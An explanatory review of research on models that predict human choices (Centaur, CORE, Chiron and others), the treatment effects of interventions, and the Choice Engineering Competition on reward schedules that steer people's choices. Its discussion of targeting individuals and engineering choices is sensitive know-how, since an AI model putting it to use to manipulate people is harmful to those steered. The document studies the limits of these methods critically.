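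Namazova and colleagues also tested the horizon task and reached a different conclusion. Their simulated players did not respond to the number of free choices, or improve from one choice to the next, the way people do. Average earnings can be similar despite such differences, but the two teams also disagree about exploration, and neither result accounts for the other.

The distinction affects what kind of steering a model could support. Someone who sees each response before deciding what to show next can use one-step predictions, since the model predicts each choice from the person's real earlier choices rather than from its own guesses. Someone who must set a whole series of rewards or messages in advance needs a simulation that stays realistic to the end.

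Centaur did worst on a task that was not in its training data, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. People sort cards by colour, shape or number, using feedback to work out which rule applies, and the rule changes without warning. A model designed for the test predicted people's next choices better than Centaur and produced more realistic simulated sessions. Centaur's simulated participants were much more likely than real ones to stick with a rule that had stopped working, and to abandon one that still worked.

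## How accuracy changes with more data and larger models

Centaur has about 70 billion weights and was trained on roughly 10 million human choices, but we can't tell from a single model whether it needed that many weights or that much data. Oh and Gobet varied size and data separately. They started with fourteen base models of between 135 million and 14 billion weights. Base models are language models that have only been trained to predict text. They then fine-tuned each model, or trained it further, on the human choices in Psych-101, the collection of experiments used to train Centaur.

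### Familiar experiments

The table gives the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) for the smallest and largest models in two families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3. The familiar experiments are 38 tasks from Psych-101 with new participants, and the unfamiliar ones are 18 experiments not in Psych-101.

| Model | Familiar, before fine-tuning | Familiar, after | Unfamiliar, before | Unfamiliar, after |
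|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.83 | 0.54 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

On familiar experiments, fine-tuning lowered the NLL by 0.188 on average across the eight Qwen3 and Llama models. Size made much less difference. The largest fine-tuned Qwen3 model has 23 times as many weights as the smallest, but its NLL was only 0.019 lower, about a tenth of the average improvement from fine-tuning. Larger models predicted better before fine-tuning, but the smaller ones improved more and predicted nearly as well afterward.

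The formula e^(−NLL) converts an NLL into the typical probability a model gave to a person's actual choice. Fine-tuning lowered the smallest Qwen3 model's NLL from 0.731 to 0.528, which raised this probability from 48% to 59%. For the largest model, it was 60%.

These percentages are geometric means of the probabilities a model gave to the choices people made, not rates of correct guesses. If a model gives 90% to one choice and 40% to the next, the geometric mean is 60%, although the ordinary average is 65%. The percentages also combine tasks with different numbers of options, so a figure below 50% doesn't necessarily mean the model did worse than chance. On the unfamiliar experiments, the largest Qwen3 model's average NLL of 0.79 converts to 45%. In three of those 18 experiments, people gave some or all of their answers as numbers on a scale, which are much harder to predict exactly. On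 the other 15, the same model's average NLL is 0.44, or 64%.

Oh and Gobet also varied the width of the small matrices that fine-tuning adds to a model, which was eight in Centaur. With a width of four, a model needed 8 billion weights to match Centaur on familiar experiments, but with 32 it needed just 0.6 billion. (Centaur scored 0.524 when Oh and Gobet ran it. The 0.44 in its original paper isn't comparable, because that paper grouped the tasks differently.)

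Each doubling of the training data improved predictions less than the one before. Oh and Gobet trained the 14-billion-weight model on a sixteenth of the Psych-101 sessions, then an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of them. The four doublings lowered its NLL by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. If each further doubling helped about 20% less than the previous one, an unlimited supply of similar data would lower the NLL by only about 0.03 more. The typical probability the model assigned to people's actual choices would rise from 60% to 62%.

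Larger models, wider matrices and more data all help less as the NLL approaches 0.51, which suggests that the models are close to the noise ceiling for these tasks. This evidence is indirect because every model was trained in the same way. Oh and Gobet acknowledge that Psych-101 may contain patterns that this training method can't extract.

### Unfamiliar experiments

Model size mattered much more on the 18 unfamiliar experiments, which come from Psych-201, the successor to Psych-101, than on the familiar ones. The gap between the best and worst of the eight fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama models was 0.028 on familiar experiments and 0.244 on unfamiliar ones. Among the fine-tuned Qwen3 models, a tenfold increase in size improved results by 0.014 on familiar experiments and 0.104 on unfamiliar ones.

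Fine-tuning on Psych-101 didn't make up for a model's small size. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models did better on the unfamiliar experiments than the largest Qwen3 model did without fine-tuning, and all three were Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion weights.

Centaur is five times the size of the largest of these models but scored slightly worse, at 0.82 to the other model's 0.79 (lower is better). The gap comes from one experiment, in which people estimated the probability of a shock. All the models built on Llama, including Centaur, did badly on it. Without that experiment, Centaur and the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model both average 0.64. Comparing models from different families doesn't isolate the effect of size, because newer models also differ in their training data and design.

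Five experiments about language account for about two thirds of the total improvement between the smallest and largest fine-tuned Qwen3 models. In one of them, a game about working out what a speaker is referring to, the NLL fell from 1.21 to 0.80. In the ten experiments on gambling, learning from rewards and planning, the NLL fell by only about 0.04 on average.

Those ten experiments resemble many in Psych-101, so even the small models had learned most of what they needed. The large models were trained on no more experiments than the small ones, so their advantage in the language tasks probably comes from what they had learned from ordinary text.

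A wider range of experiments might help small models too, but Oh and Gobet didn't test this. Each of their smaller training sets included all 160 experiments, with fewer participants per experiment. They suspect that adding new kinds of experiments would now help more than adding participants.

### Scale without fine-tuning

In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested whether making language models bigger is enough to make them better at predicting people. They compared 85 small base models with the same design and source of training text but different amounts of training computation. On Psych-101, error fell steadily as computation rose over a hundredfold range, and computation explained 97% of the variation between models.

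Scale does little for some tasks, though the average doesn't show this. Ziems and colleagues don't expect scale alone to improve predictions on at least a third of the Psych-101 tasks. In one of these, where people chose between options with related rewards, more computation made no difference. In seven others, including the CPC18 gambles, lowering the error hardly increased the number of correct predictions.

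To check whether the models only needed more training, Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Larger models still did not do significantly better on CPC18. Oh and Gobet's scores suggest that the base models lacked examples of people choosing between gambles, and that extra size did little to make up for this. The NLL on CPC18 was 0.41 for the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.40 for the largest, and fine-tuning lowered these to 0.35 and 0.33.

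Ziems and colleagues estimate from their trends that raising accuracy on one slot-machine task from 72% to 90% would take about 40 times as much computation. That estimate may be too low, because it depends on the trend continuing and on people being consistent enough for 90% to be possible. Forecasts of people's lives look much harder to improve. The best model used people's earlier answers to a long-running American survey to predict their answers in the 2019 wave, and 65% of its predictions were correct. Raising that to 70% would take over 1,000 times as much computation.

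Scale also helps more with some populations than others. The researchers compared how well 35 larger models predicted opinion surveys. General ability explained 60% of the differences between models for Canadians, but only 6% for Pakistanis. It explained more for places whose cities appeared more often in a sample of web text, which suggests that a generally capable model can still have too little information about a particular group.

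Adding data may improve predictions more when the data record behaviour outside the laboratory. *LUMOS* (2025) describes a model that predicts what users will do. Doubling its data reduced its error by about 3.3%, and the reported trend for model size implies a reduction of about 10% per doubling. By comparison, the last doubling of Psych-101 reduced the error of Oh and Gobet's largest model by about 1.5%. But the LUMOS data experiments used a network of only 7 million weights, which had much more room to improve than a fine-tuned language model.

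### What post-training does

Most people use post-trained models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions, solve problems or process images. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compares such models with the base models they were made from.

They assembled Psych-201 for this, mainly from transcripts that other researchers contributed after a public call. It contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people, about 3.5 times as many people as Psych-101, and often records participants' age, nationality and answers to questionnaires. The researchers used these details to test whether describing a person in the prompt improves predictions.

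They measured how much post-training worsened the scores with Cohen's d, the difference between two models' average NLLs divided by the standard deviation of the scores. They calculated d for each experiment, and the average was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that also process images. These effects are small. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.11 means that a randomly chosen score from the post-trained model is worse than one from the base model about 53% of the time. But the base model scored better in almost every comparison.

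The gap has grown in newer models. For instruction-following models in the Qwen family, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same generations. The study covered only models with openly available weights, so it doesn't directly measure the effect in closed systems such as ChatGPT or Claude.

One possible explanation is that post-training makes models overconfident without changing which choice they predict as most likely. That would worsen their NLL but leave their accuracy unchanged, so Binz and colleagues checked accuracy in experiments with distinct options. Post-trained models were less accurate too, so post-training must have changed the predicted choice in some cases. Overconfidence may still account for part of the gap.

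The losses were largest in experiments on reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues suggest that post-training rewards correct answers, while people often rely on shortcuts and make mistakes. But further training can make a model better at predicting people if that is its purpose. Centaur predicted people better than its base model did on tasks that were new to it, with an average d of 0.28.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found an exception. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on more than 10,000 human decisions in repeated games, including bargaining, persuasion and negotiation. The base model was the better predictor nearly ten times as often as the post-trained one. But post-trained models better predicted decisions in one-off games, choices between lotteries, and the first round of the repeated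 games.

Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training pulls a model's predictions towards what a sensible player ought to do. Such predictions work well when people meet a simple problem for the first time, but badly once people start rewarding cooperation, retaliating, or adapting to earlier events.

The two studies disagree about isolated gambles. Binz and colleagues found that post-training made predictions worse in every kind of experiment, including risky choice. The disagreement may arise partly because a Psych-201 transcript covers a person's whole session, so most predictions come after a history of earlier choices. A long conversation with a chatbot also has a history, so testing only the assistant that a company releases could underestimate how well its base model predicts people in those conversations.

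### CORE, a much smaller model

If a model with 0.6 billion weights can match Centaur on familiar experiments, a far smaller one might too. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, October 2026) describes CORE ("contextual retrieval and encoding"), a model with 452,608 weights, about 155,000 times fewer than Centaur. CORE learned only from 7,036,442 choices in 137 experiments from Psych-201, not from ordinary text.

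CORE reads a transcript as a series of phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, and represents each one as a list of 128 numbers. Its main component is an associative memory, a table of numbers H that links keys to stored content. At each phoneme, a memory layer does the following:

1. It computes a key k from its current input x. The key works like an address in the memory.
2. It lets the old contents of the memory fade, multiplying them by forgetting factors α between 0 and 1.
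3. It looks up what the faded memory holds under k, and treats this as a prediction of x.
4. It subtracts the prediction from x. The remainder, v, is the prediction error.
5. It stores v under k, scaled by learning rates β between 0 and 1.
6. It computes a query q, retrieves whatever is stored under similar keys, and adds this to x.

Steps 2 to 5 amount to one equation, in which diag(·) means that each feature has its own factor:

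H(new) = H(old) · diag(α) + diag(β) · v · kᵀ

In a version with single numbers, if the input is 1 and the faded memory predicts 0.6, the error is 0.4. A learning rate of 0.5 then adds 0.2 to the memory, so the same key now retrieves 0.8. If the next forgetting factor is 0.9, that value falls to 0.72. An input that the memory already predicts perfectly adds nothing, which leaves room for new information.

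CORE recomputes α and β from each input, so it can learn when to forget. In experiments with several separate games, Binz and Schulz found that one part of the memory lasted a fifth as long at the boundary between games as at the end of a game.

CORE stacks six of these layers and converts the last one's output into a probability for each button. A single layer can recognise a repeated input but can't learn that a particular choice led to a reward. Removing five of the six layers raised the NLL by about 0.17 per choice. Removing forgetting raised it by 0.02, and storing raw inputs instead of prediction errors raised it by less than 0.01. Stacking layers therefore improved predictions far more than storing prediction errors did, although the theory of learning from errors has a much longer history in psychology.

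### Was the comparison with Centaur even?

On held-out sessions, CORE's NLL was 0.44 per choice, which means it typically assigned a probability of 64% to the choice the person made. Centaur's NLL was 0.65, which corresponds to 52%. CORE predicted choices better than Centaur in 47 of the 62 studies that the experiments came from.

The comparison favoured CORE, which was tested on new people from the same studies it was trained on. Centaur was trained only on Psych-101. Judging by the lists of studies in the two collections, only about 19 of the 62 studies had contributed data to Psych-101, so for about two thirds of them Centaur was predicting experiments that were not in its training data.

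The transcripts also differed, because Binz and Schulz had AI systems rewrite them with new markers around people's responses. Even the studies Centaur was trained on may therefore have been in an unfamiliar format. These differences don't explain everything, because even if CORE outperformed Centaur on all 43 or so studies that were new to Centaur, it must also have done so on about four that weren't.

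A comparison with a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, was fairer. Binz and Schulz trained one with the same number of layers on the same sessions, and CORE beat it in all 62 studies, with an NLL of 0.44 against 0.55. The Transformer's input was word fragments instead of phonemes, but a version of CORE trained on word fragments still scored 0.45. CORE's design clearly suits this amount of data. But the researchers did not test a language model fine-tuned on the same 137 experiments, which would be a stronger baseline than a small Transformer with no earlier training.

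They also did not test CORE on studies left out of its training. Oh and Gobet's results suggest that a small model would struggle on such studies.

### Which effects CORE reproduced

Binz and Schulz then had CORE simulate whole sessions and checked whether the simulations reproduced 67 effects that the original studies had reported in people, such as exploring more when they have time to use what they learn. They counted an effect as reproduced if it was statistically significant in the right direction, or if it was absent where the original study had predicted no effect.

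| Kind of effect | Reproduced |
|---|---|
| Exploration | 11 of 11 |
| Learning from rewards | 10 of 11 |
| Risky choices, and payments now or later | 9 of 13 |
| Planning | 4 of 6 |
| Learning categories and functions | 9 of 14 |
| Language and social judgement | 7 of 12 |
| Total | 50 of 67 |

Simulation is a harder test than predicting the next choice, but CORE's training data included the studies that found these effects, so it was reproducing patterns it could have learned rather than predicting the results of new experiments. Some of the failures may also be due to chance. Six of the 17 missed effects went in the right direction without reaching significance, and some of those six were also unreliable in people, reappearing only 65% to 85% of the time when the researchers resampled the original participants.

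Other failures are systematic. CORE could not reliably identify ungrammatical sentences, because its only information about English came from the transcripts. More data from slot-machine experiments would not fix that. It also has no mechanism for planning ahead, and it missed some effects of the order in which people practise different tasks.

Two of the effects that CORE missed are close to methods of influence. People's judgements in moral dilemmas changed with the wording, and shoppers favoured quality over price more when an inferior third product was on offer. CORE reproduced neither effect, although it had been trained on choices from both studies.

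## Predicting particular people and the effects of treatments

Someone who wants to manipulate people needs more than good average forecasts, because targeting depends on differences between people. Suppose a shop can send each customer one of two letters, and half the customers buy only if they get letter A while the other half buy only if they get letter B. A model that gives every customer a 50% chance of buying with either letter predicts the share of buyers perfectly, but it doesn't help the shop choose which letter to send to whom. If the shop could tell the two groups apart, it could sell to everyone.

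Steering people depends on the treatment effect, which is the difference between what they do with an intervention and what they would have done without it. Suppose 60% of customers buy without a letter and 62% buy with one, but a model forecasts 62% without and 60% with. Each forecast is off by only two percentage points, much less than the best models in CPC18 typically were, yet the model wrongly predicts that the letter reduces purchases. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes the general point in its title.

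### Chiron's three tasks

In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained one model, Chiron, to predict both individuals' behaviour and treatment effects. They fine-tuned it from an open Qwen language model with about 35 billion weights and released it in November 2026. Their training and test data contain 288,307 person records and 1.41 million decisions. About a fifth of each total is artificial. Both totals include simulated participants, and the records also include questionnaires and first-person stories that the team generated to fill gaps.

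Chiron learned three tasks together:

1. **Measuring traits.** The model reads a person's writing or questionnaire answers and estimates scores for traits, moods and values, 109 in all. For most of the real people in the data, the correct score comes from a questionnaire the person filled in.
2. **Predicting individual answers.** The model sees some of a person's answers and predicts others. From someone's views on family and work, for example, it might predict whether they think cheating on taxes is ever justified.
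3. **Simulating experiments.** The model reads what participants in one condition of an experiment were told, and generates answers for a whole group of them.

For the first task, Chiron does not write out a score as text. Once it has read the records, its internal state is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as an arrow. Chiron scales the arrow to a standard length and subtracts the average arrow, which removes what most records have in common, such as their format. It then compares the remainder with a direction it has learned for each trait:

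score = a · cos(θ) + b

Here θ is the angle between the remainder and the trait's direction, and a and b put the result on the right scale. The anxiety score is highest when the remainder points in the anxiety direction.

Data for the third task were limited because published studies often report only averages and spreads, not individual answers. Ye and colleagues therefore constructed participants for 63 experiments. They took answers that language models had given to the same questions, reweighted them, and edited as few as possible until the averages, spreads and treatment effects matched the published human results. All the constructed participants in a condition have the same prompt but answer differently, so Chiron learned to produce a range of answers instead of repeating the most typical one.

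### How well Chiron predicts individuals

Chiron estimated people's traits from their personal writing, and its estimates had an average correlation of 0.390 with their own reports. The three frontier models compared with it (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) had average correlations between 0.320 and 0.353. A correlation of 0.39 means the estimates account for about 15% of the variation between people, so even the best of these models gets only a rough profile from someone's essays or posts.

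On the second task, Chiron predicted 50.4% of withheld answers correctly, averaged over 29 domains, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for the frontier models. Of the 4,767 test cases, 4,082 are answers to questionnaires or surveys, although Ye and colleagues call the domains behavioural. The others involve personal writing, and the model has to predict things like the writer's mental-health condition or habits. None of the test cases is a choice with money at stake.

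Chiron had trained on other people's answers to most of the same questionnaires, in many cases 12,000 people's, while the frontier models were given only the records of the person being predicted. Some of Chiron's lead may therefore come from having learned how people usually answer. The paper does not test this by comparing Chiron with a simple statistical baseline, such as always guessing the most common answer to each question.

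The results for less familiar questionnaires fit this explanation. Chiron beat the best frontier model by almost ten percentage points (52.2% against 42.5%) in the 25 domains included in its prediction training, and by about two (39.1% against 37.0%) in the four that were left out. Three of those four had still been used to train its trait scores. The fourth, a personality survey called SAPA-2022, was entirely new to it. There, Chiron got 34.3% right and the best frontier model 34.0%, a difference well within sampling error.

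### How well Chiron predicts treatment effects

Ye and colleagues tested the third task on 15 experiments that they had kept out of training.

| Measure | Chiron | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in effect size (25 effects) | 0.224 | 1.254 to 3.895 |
| Correlation with the human effect sizes | 0.87 | 0.54 to 0.70 |
| Effects in the right direction (out of 42) | 38 | 33 to 35 |

The first row uses Cohen's d, which here is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If the treatment group's average rating is 4.5, the control group's is 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1, then d is 0.5. If a model forecasts both averages exactly but its simulated participants' ratings have a standard deviation of 0.1, its d is 5. Language models' simulated participants tend to give answers that are too similar. In one of the studies,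 each frontier model gave answers that didn't vary at all in a pair of conditions.

The large gap in the first row therefore reflects spread more than a model's ability to predict what a treatment does. Forecasting no effect every time would give an error equal to the average size of the true effects. That forecast would have beaten all three frontier models unless the average was above 1.25, which would be extremely large for psychology. Ye and colleagues don't report how the no-effect forecast would have compared with Chiron.

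Someone choosing between two messages mainly needs to know which one works better, so the other two rows are more relevant to steering people. Chiron still leads there, but by less. It got the direction right for three more effects than the best frontier model did. The test may also have been fairly easy, because, judging by their labels, eight of the 15 experiments appear to come from the same papers as experiments in the training data.

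Chiron predicted statistically significant effects less often than the other models. It correctly predicted no significant effect in 14 comparisons where the human study had found none, while the frontier models did so in two to four. But it detected only 20 of the real effects, compared with 29 to 31 for the frontier models.

### Which personal information helps

The simplest way to personalise a forecast is to describe the person in the prompt. Binz and colleagues tried this with Psych-201, their collection of experiment transcripts. Before each transcript, they put a short mock interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire scores, where available. Predictions hardly changed, and the effect on the models' scores (Cohen's d) ranged from −0.02 to 0.02. The result was the same for experiments on development, where age is known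 to affect behaviour.

One possible reason is that a transcript already contains the person's earlier choices in the same task, which may reveal anything their age would suggest. But descriptions that include details like age also help little when a model has none of the person's earlier answers.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compares several kinds of personal information for predicting what a person will say and do. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their life story and views on society. The participants also filled in surveys and played five economic games for real money, including one in which they decided how much to share with a stranger. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 then tried to answer as each person would. The survey column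 in the table covers 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study of attitudes. The games column gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

| Information used | Survey answers correct | Error in paid games |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common survey answer, average game choice) | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
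| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own responses two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

Predictions that used demographics were about one percentage point more accurate than guessing the most common answer. The demographics seem to have led the model to imitate a stereotype, since its answers matched those of a simulation with no personal information 75% of the time and those of the actual person only 61% of the time.

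Interviews and survey answers helped much more. In the interviews, people stated the answers to about 10% of the survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about another 40%. For example, the model could infer from a remark about being a full-time student that the person probably had no supervisor at work. Removing a random 80% of the transcript reduced accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

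*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) repeats an earlier headline figure that these simulated people reached 85% of participants' own consistency, but always guessing the most common answer already reaches 75% by the same measure (59.3 divided by 79.5). Completeness instead measures how far predictions get from that baseline (0%) to the person's own consistency (100%). Predictions based on demographics score 5%, those based on interviews 50%, and those based on interviews and survey answers together 67%.

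None of this improved predictions in the games. The simulated players stayed closer than real people to the choices that would earn them the most, and two hours of conversation did not correct this. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model on other participants' choices in the same games, which lowered the error to 0.24. But that model made the same prediction for nearly everyone, so it was more accurate for the group without capturing how its members differed.

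### Predicting one paid choice from another

Paid choices do contain information about a person's other paid choices. *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (Aguiar, 2026) used data on 1,000 American adults who each filled in 26 price lists. In a typical list, each row offers a choice between a lottery and a guaranteed sum, and the sum rises from row to row. The row at which a person switches from the lottery to the money shows roughly what the lottery is worth to them. Other lists involved, for example, waiting for a larger payment, risking a loss, or dividing money with someone else.

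Aguiar sorted the lists into eight domains, hid one domain for each person, and used TabFM to predict where that person had switched. Google had trained TabFM on artificial tables of data. Aguiar didn't train it further, but for each hidden list gave it 100 other people's answers as examples.

On 100 people held out for the final test, TabFM missed the switching row by an average of 3.54 rows, compared with 4.29 for predicting the median person's answer, an improvement of 17%. To check where the gain came from, Aguiar shuffled the visible choices between people, so that each record mixed different people's answers. The error rose to 4.55 rows, worse than predicting the median. The model had evidently relied on the choices in each record coming from the same person.

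Another test hid only one list at a time, for all 1,000 people, and varied the information the model was given about them. Some of the visible lists were closely related to the hidden one, which made the task easier. The scores are the share of predictions within two rows of the correct one.

| Information about the person | Within two rows |
|---|---|
| None (median of 100 other people) | 38.6% |
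| Profile only | 31.6% |
| Profile and five other choices | 44.6% |
| 25 other choices, no profile | 69.2% |
| Profile and 25 other choices | 69.9% |

The profile included age, education, income and scores on reasoning tests. Using the profile alone gave worse predictions than using no information about the person, probably because the model found chance patterns in its 100 examples. A standard method based on decision trees got 67.7% with the full information, so most of the signal is in the choices themselves, and an ordinary model can extract it.

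Four of these eight domains concern gambles with different kinds of odds, so hiding one of them still leaves similar choices visible. When Aguiar repeated the hidden-domain test on all 1,000 people, the average error fell in every domain except choices between earlier and later payments, which have the least to do with gambling. The method also depended on examples from other people in the hidden domain. Without them, TabFM was barely better than the median. A company using this method would therefore first have to try an offer on a hundred or so other customers.

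These findings are consistent if personal information mainly predicts behaviour of the same kind. Survey answers and interviews predicted other survey answers, and paid choices predicted other paid choices, but two hours of interviews and many questionnaires did not predict how people would play for money. Demographic details were too coarse to help much in predicting either survey answers or paid choices. Chiron's results fit this pattern, because it mostly predicts questionnaire answers from other questionnaire answers.

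The individual track of CPC18 looks like an exception, since people's earlier choices didn't help entrants predict their later ones. But that test was small, and its gambles were mostly random combinations of payoffs and odds. Economists designed the price lists, by contrast, to measure stable preferences, and the row where a person switches reveals more about them than a single choice between two options.

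If this is right, a record of how someone responded to past offers would be more useful for targeting than a detailed personality profile. A model's accuracy on questionnaires would also be weak evidence that it could predict what the same people will do when something is at stake.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

Several research teams have tested whether language models can predict the treatment effects measured in human experiments. In the best-known work, published in *Nature* in 2026, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues had models simulate participants, mainly in survey experiments from psychology and political science, and used the simulated answers to predict the results. According to Ye and colleagues' summary of this research, the simulations often get the direction of an effect right but severely exaggerate its size. They also often produce effects where human studies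 found none, as Cui, Li and Zhou reported in 2025 after using language models to replicate experiments from psychology and management.

Park and colleagues saw the same problems in five experiments. Simulated people based on demographics exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and adding interviews and survey answers reduced this only to 4.9. In one experiment that had almost no effect on the human participants (Cohen's d of 0.04), the demographic simulation showed a significant positive effect and the simulation based on survey answers showed a significant negative one. Even so, the simulated and human effect sizes correlated at 0.92 in the version with the most personal information. Five experiments are too few to put much weight on that figure, but it suggests that a model can rank interventions fairly well while getting the size of their effects badly wrong.

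In a larger test, *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments, which study people in everyday settings, with 78% accuracy. Predictions were less reliable for experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so some of the results may have been in the models' training data.

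*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) largely avoided this problem by testing each model only on results that became public after its training data ended. The models read the plans researchers had registered in advance and forecast the effects without web access. For one question, they forecast how much a set of pricing schemes would change the share of a shop's visitors who bought something.

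The most recent model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its forecasts were off by an average of 0.098 standard deviations, compared with 0.122 for a baseline that predicted the average effect in the other papers. The difference is clearer in the squared errors, after subtracting the part that comes from sampling error in the experiments. By this measure, Astra's error was 0.0145, which is 55% lower than the baseline's 0.0323. Predicting no effect gave an error of 0.0383.

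These forecasts were not greatly exaggerated. A line fitted through Astra's forecasts and the actual results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would mean that they changed by equal amounts. Vivalt's method probably explains much of the contrast with simulated participants. Vivalt asked for most effects in their original units, such as percentage points, and then divided them by a standard deviation taken from human data, so a model that underestimates how much people vary can't inflate its effect sizes by doing so.

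Asking directly also changes which models are suitable. All six models that Vivalt tested are post-trained, and Binz and colleagues found that post-training makes a model slightly worse at predicting people's individual responses. Apparently, a model can be mediocre at imitating a participant and still be good at judging what participants will do.

Vivalt's sample may make the models look more accurate than they would be on other studies. Only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions drawn from the plans passed every check, mostly because the papers did not report a matching result, and studies with detailed plans may be easier to forecast. Also, no one searched for the intervention with the highest forecast, and such a search would tend to select forecasts that are too high. The models' uncertainty estimates offer some protection against this, because someone searching for an effective message could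 discard those with the most uncertain forecasts. For five of the six models, ranges that should have contained 80% of the results contained between 75% and 83%, and wider ranges went with larger errors.

### Effects on one person

Targeted steering needs a forecast of how much an intervention will change a particular person's behaviour, which is more than either kind of forecast gives on its own. Some of the shop's customers would buy without any letter. A model could identify them perfectly, and the shop would still gain nothing by writing to them. It needs to find the customers for whom

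P(buy with the letter) − P(buy without it)

is large, and these may be people whose overall chance of buying is quite low.

Researchers can't check a forecast of how a letter will affect one customer, because no one can observe the same customer at the same moment both with and without the letter. They can check such forecasts for groups. A model forecasts the letter's effect on each customer, and the researchers send the letter to a random half. They then see whether it made more difference among the customers with the highest forecasts.

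Neither Chiron's tests nor those of Park and colleagues measured how well a model predicts a treatment's effect on a particular person. Both teams predicted individual answers and average treatment effects, but scored them separately, and Park and colleagues say that effects within small subgroups need further evaluation. Ye and colleagues warn that inferring people's dispositions and how they respond to framing could enable targeted persuasion or manipulation. Their results show some ability to do each, mostly on questionnaires and written scenarios, but they do not measure the two together. Trials of personalised persuasion come closer, because they compare the effects of messages tailored to the recipient with those of generic ones.

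## The Choice Engineering Competition

In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) invited researchers to compete at steering people towards one of two options. The competition scored entries on how far they could move people's choices, instead of how well they could forecast them. Dan and Loewenstein wanted to know whether quantitative models of choice would steer people better than psychological rules of thumb.

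"Choice engineering" is the use of quantitative models to shape choices. The name is a play on "choice architecture", the economist Richard Thaler's term for influencing people with qualitative principles, such as the tendency for first impressions to last.

### Twenty-five rewards each

Each participant makes 100 choices between two options, one of which is secretly the target. On some trials an option pays one cent. After each choice, the screen shows whether the chosen option paid, but not whether the other one would have. The designer decides on which trials each option pays, but must assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The score is the percentage of choices that go to the target, averaged over participants.

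The designer has the same number of rewards to assign to each option and must fix the schedule in advance, so the designer can influence people only through timing. A person who always chooses the target earns 25 cents, and so does a person who always avoids it. If the designer could divide the rewards freely, the best plan would be to put them all on the target, and the result would show only that people prefer the option that pays more. Dan and Loewenstein compare the task to organising a weekly seminar with a limited number of interesting speakers, and deciding when each should appear to keep attendance high all year.

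Placing the rewards at random favours neither option, so the expected score is 50%. The competition's data page, *Model Calibration (prior to the competition)*, offered entrants the choices that 400 people had made on 20 random schedules. The organisers chose a budget of 25 because their simulations suggested it gave the best chance of identifying which entry had the right model.

### Fixed and reactive schedules

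The competition had two tracks. In the static track, entrants fixed both sequences of rewards before the session, choosing from about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possibilities. In the dynamic track, they wrote a program that used each person's choices so far to set which options would carry a reward on the next trial.

A choice architect might put the target's rewards on the first 25 trials, to make a good first impression, and the other option's rewards on the last 25. Dan and Loewenstein tried this on a simulated person who followed Q-learning, a standard model of learning from rewards. A Q-learner keeps a value for each option, usually chooses the option with the higher value, and updates that value after seeing the result:

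new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × reward

The reward is 1 or 0, and α is the learning rate. Suppose α is 0.2 and the learner chooses the target and is rewarded on each of the first 25 trials. The target's value rises to almost 1, but ten unrewarded choices of the target then reduce it to about 0.11, with 65 trials left. A choice engineer who knows the formula can simulate many schedules and keep the one that produces the most target choices.

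| Schedule | Target choices by the simulated Q-learner |
|---|---|
| Static, early rewards on the target | 55% |
| Static, optimised for Q-learning | 64% |
| Static, optimised for a different model (CATIE) | 53% |
| Dynamic, optimised for Q-learning | 70% |
| Dynamic, optimised for CATIE | 52% |

An engineer with the right model easily beat the rule of thumb, while one with the wrong model did slightly worse than it. Reacting to the learner's choices added six points, but only when the model was right.

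### CATIE

*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that choice engineering was the most successful approach in the competition. Real participants do not behave like Q-learners, and according to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the most effective schedule used CATIE, a model by Ori Plonsky and Ido Erev. It significantly outperformed schedules that used Q-learning or intuition alone.

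CATIE combines the four tendencies in its name:

- **Contingent average:** people look back to earlier occasions when the latest results were the same as now, and choose what paid best after them.
- **Trend:** they respond to signs that an option is getting better or worse.
- **Inertia:** they repeat their last choice.
- **Exploration:** they sometimes try an option to see what it does.

The contingent average is the biggest departure from Q-learning. An invented stretch of nine trials shows how a designer could use it.

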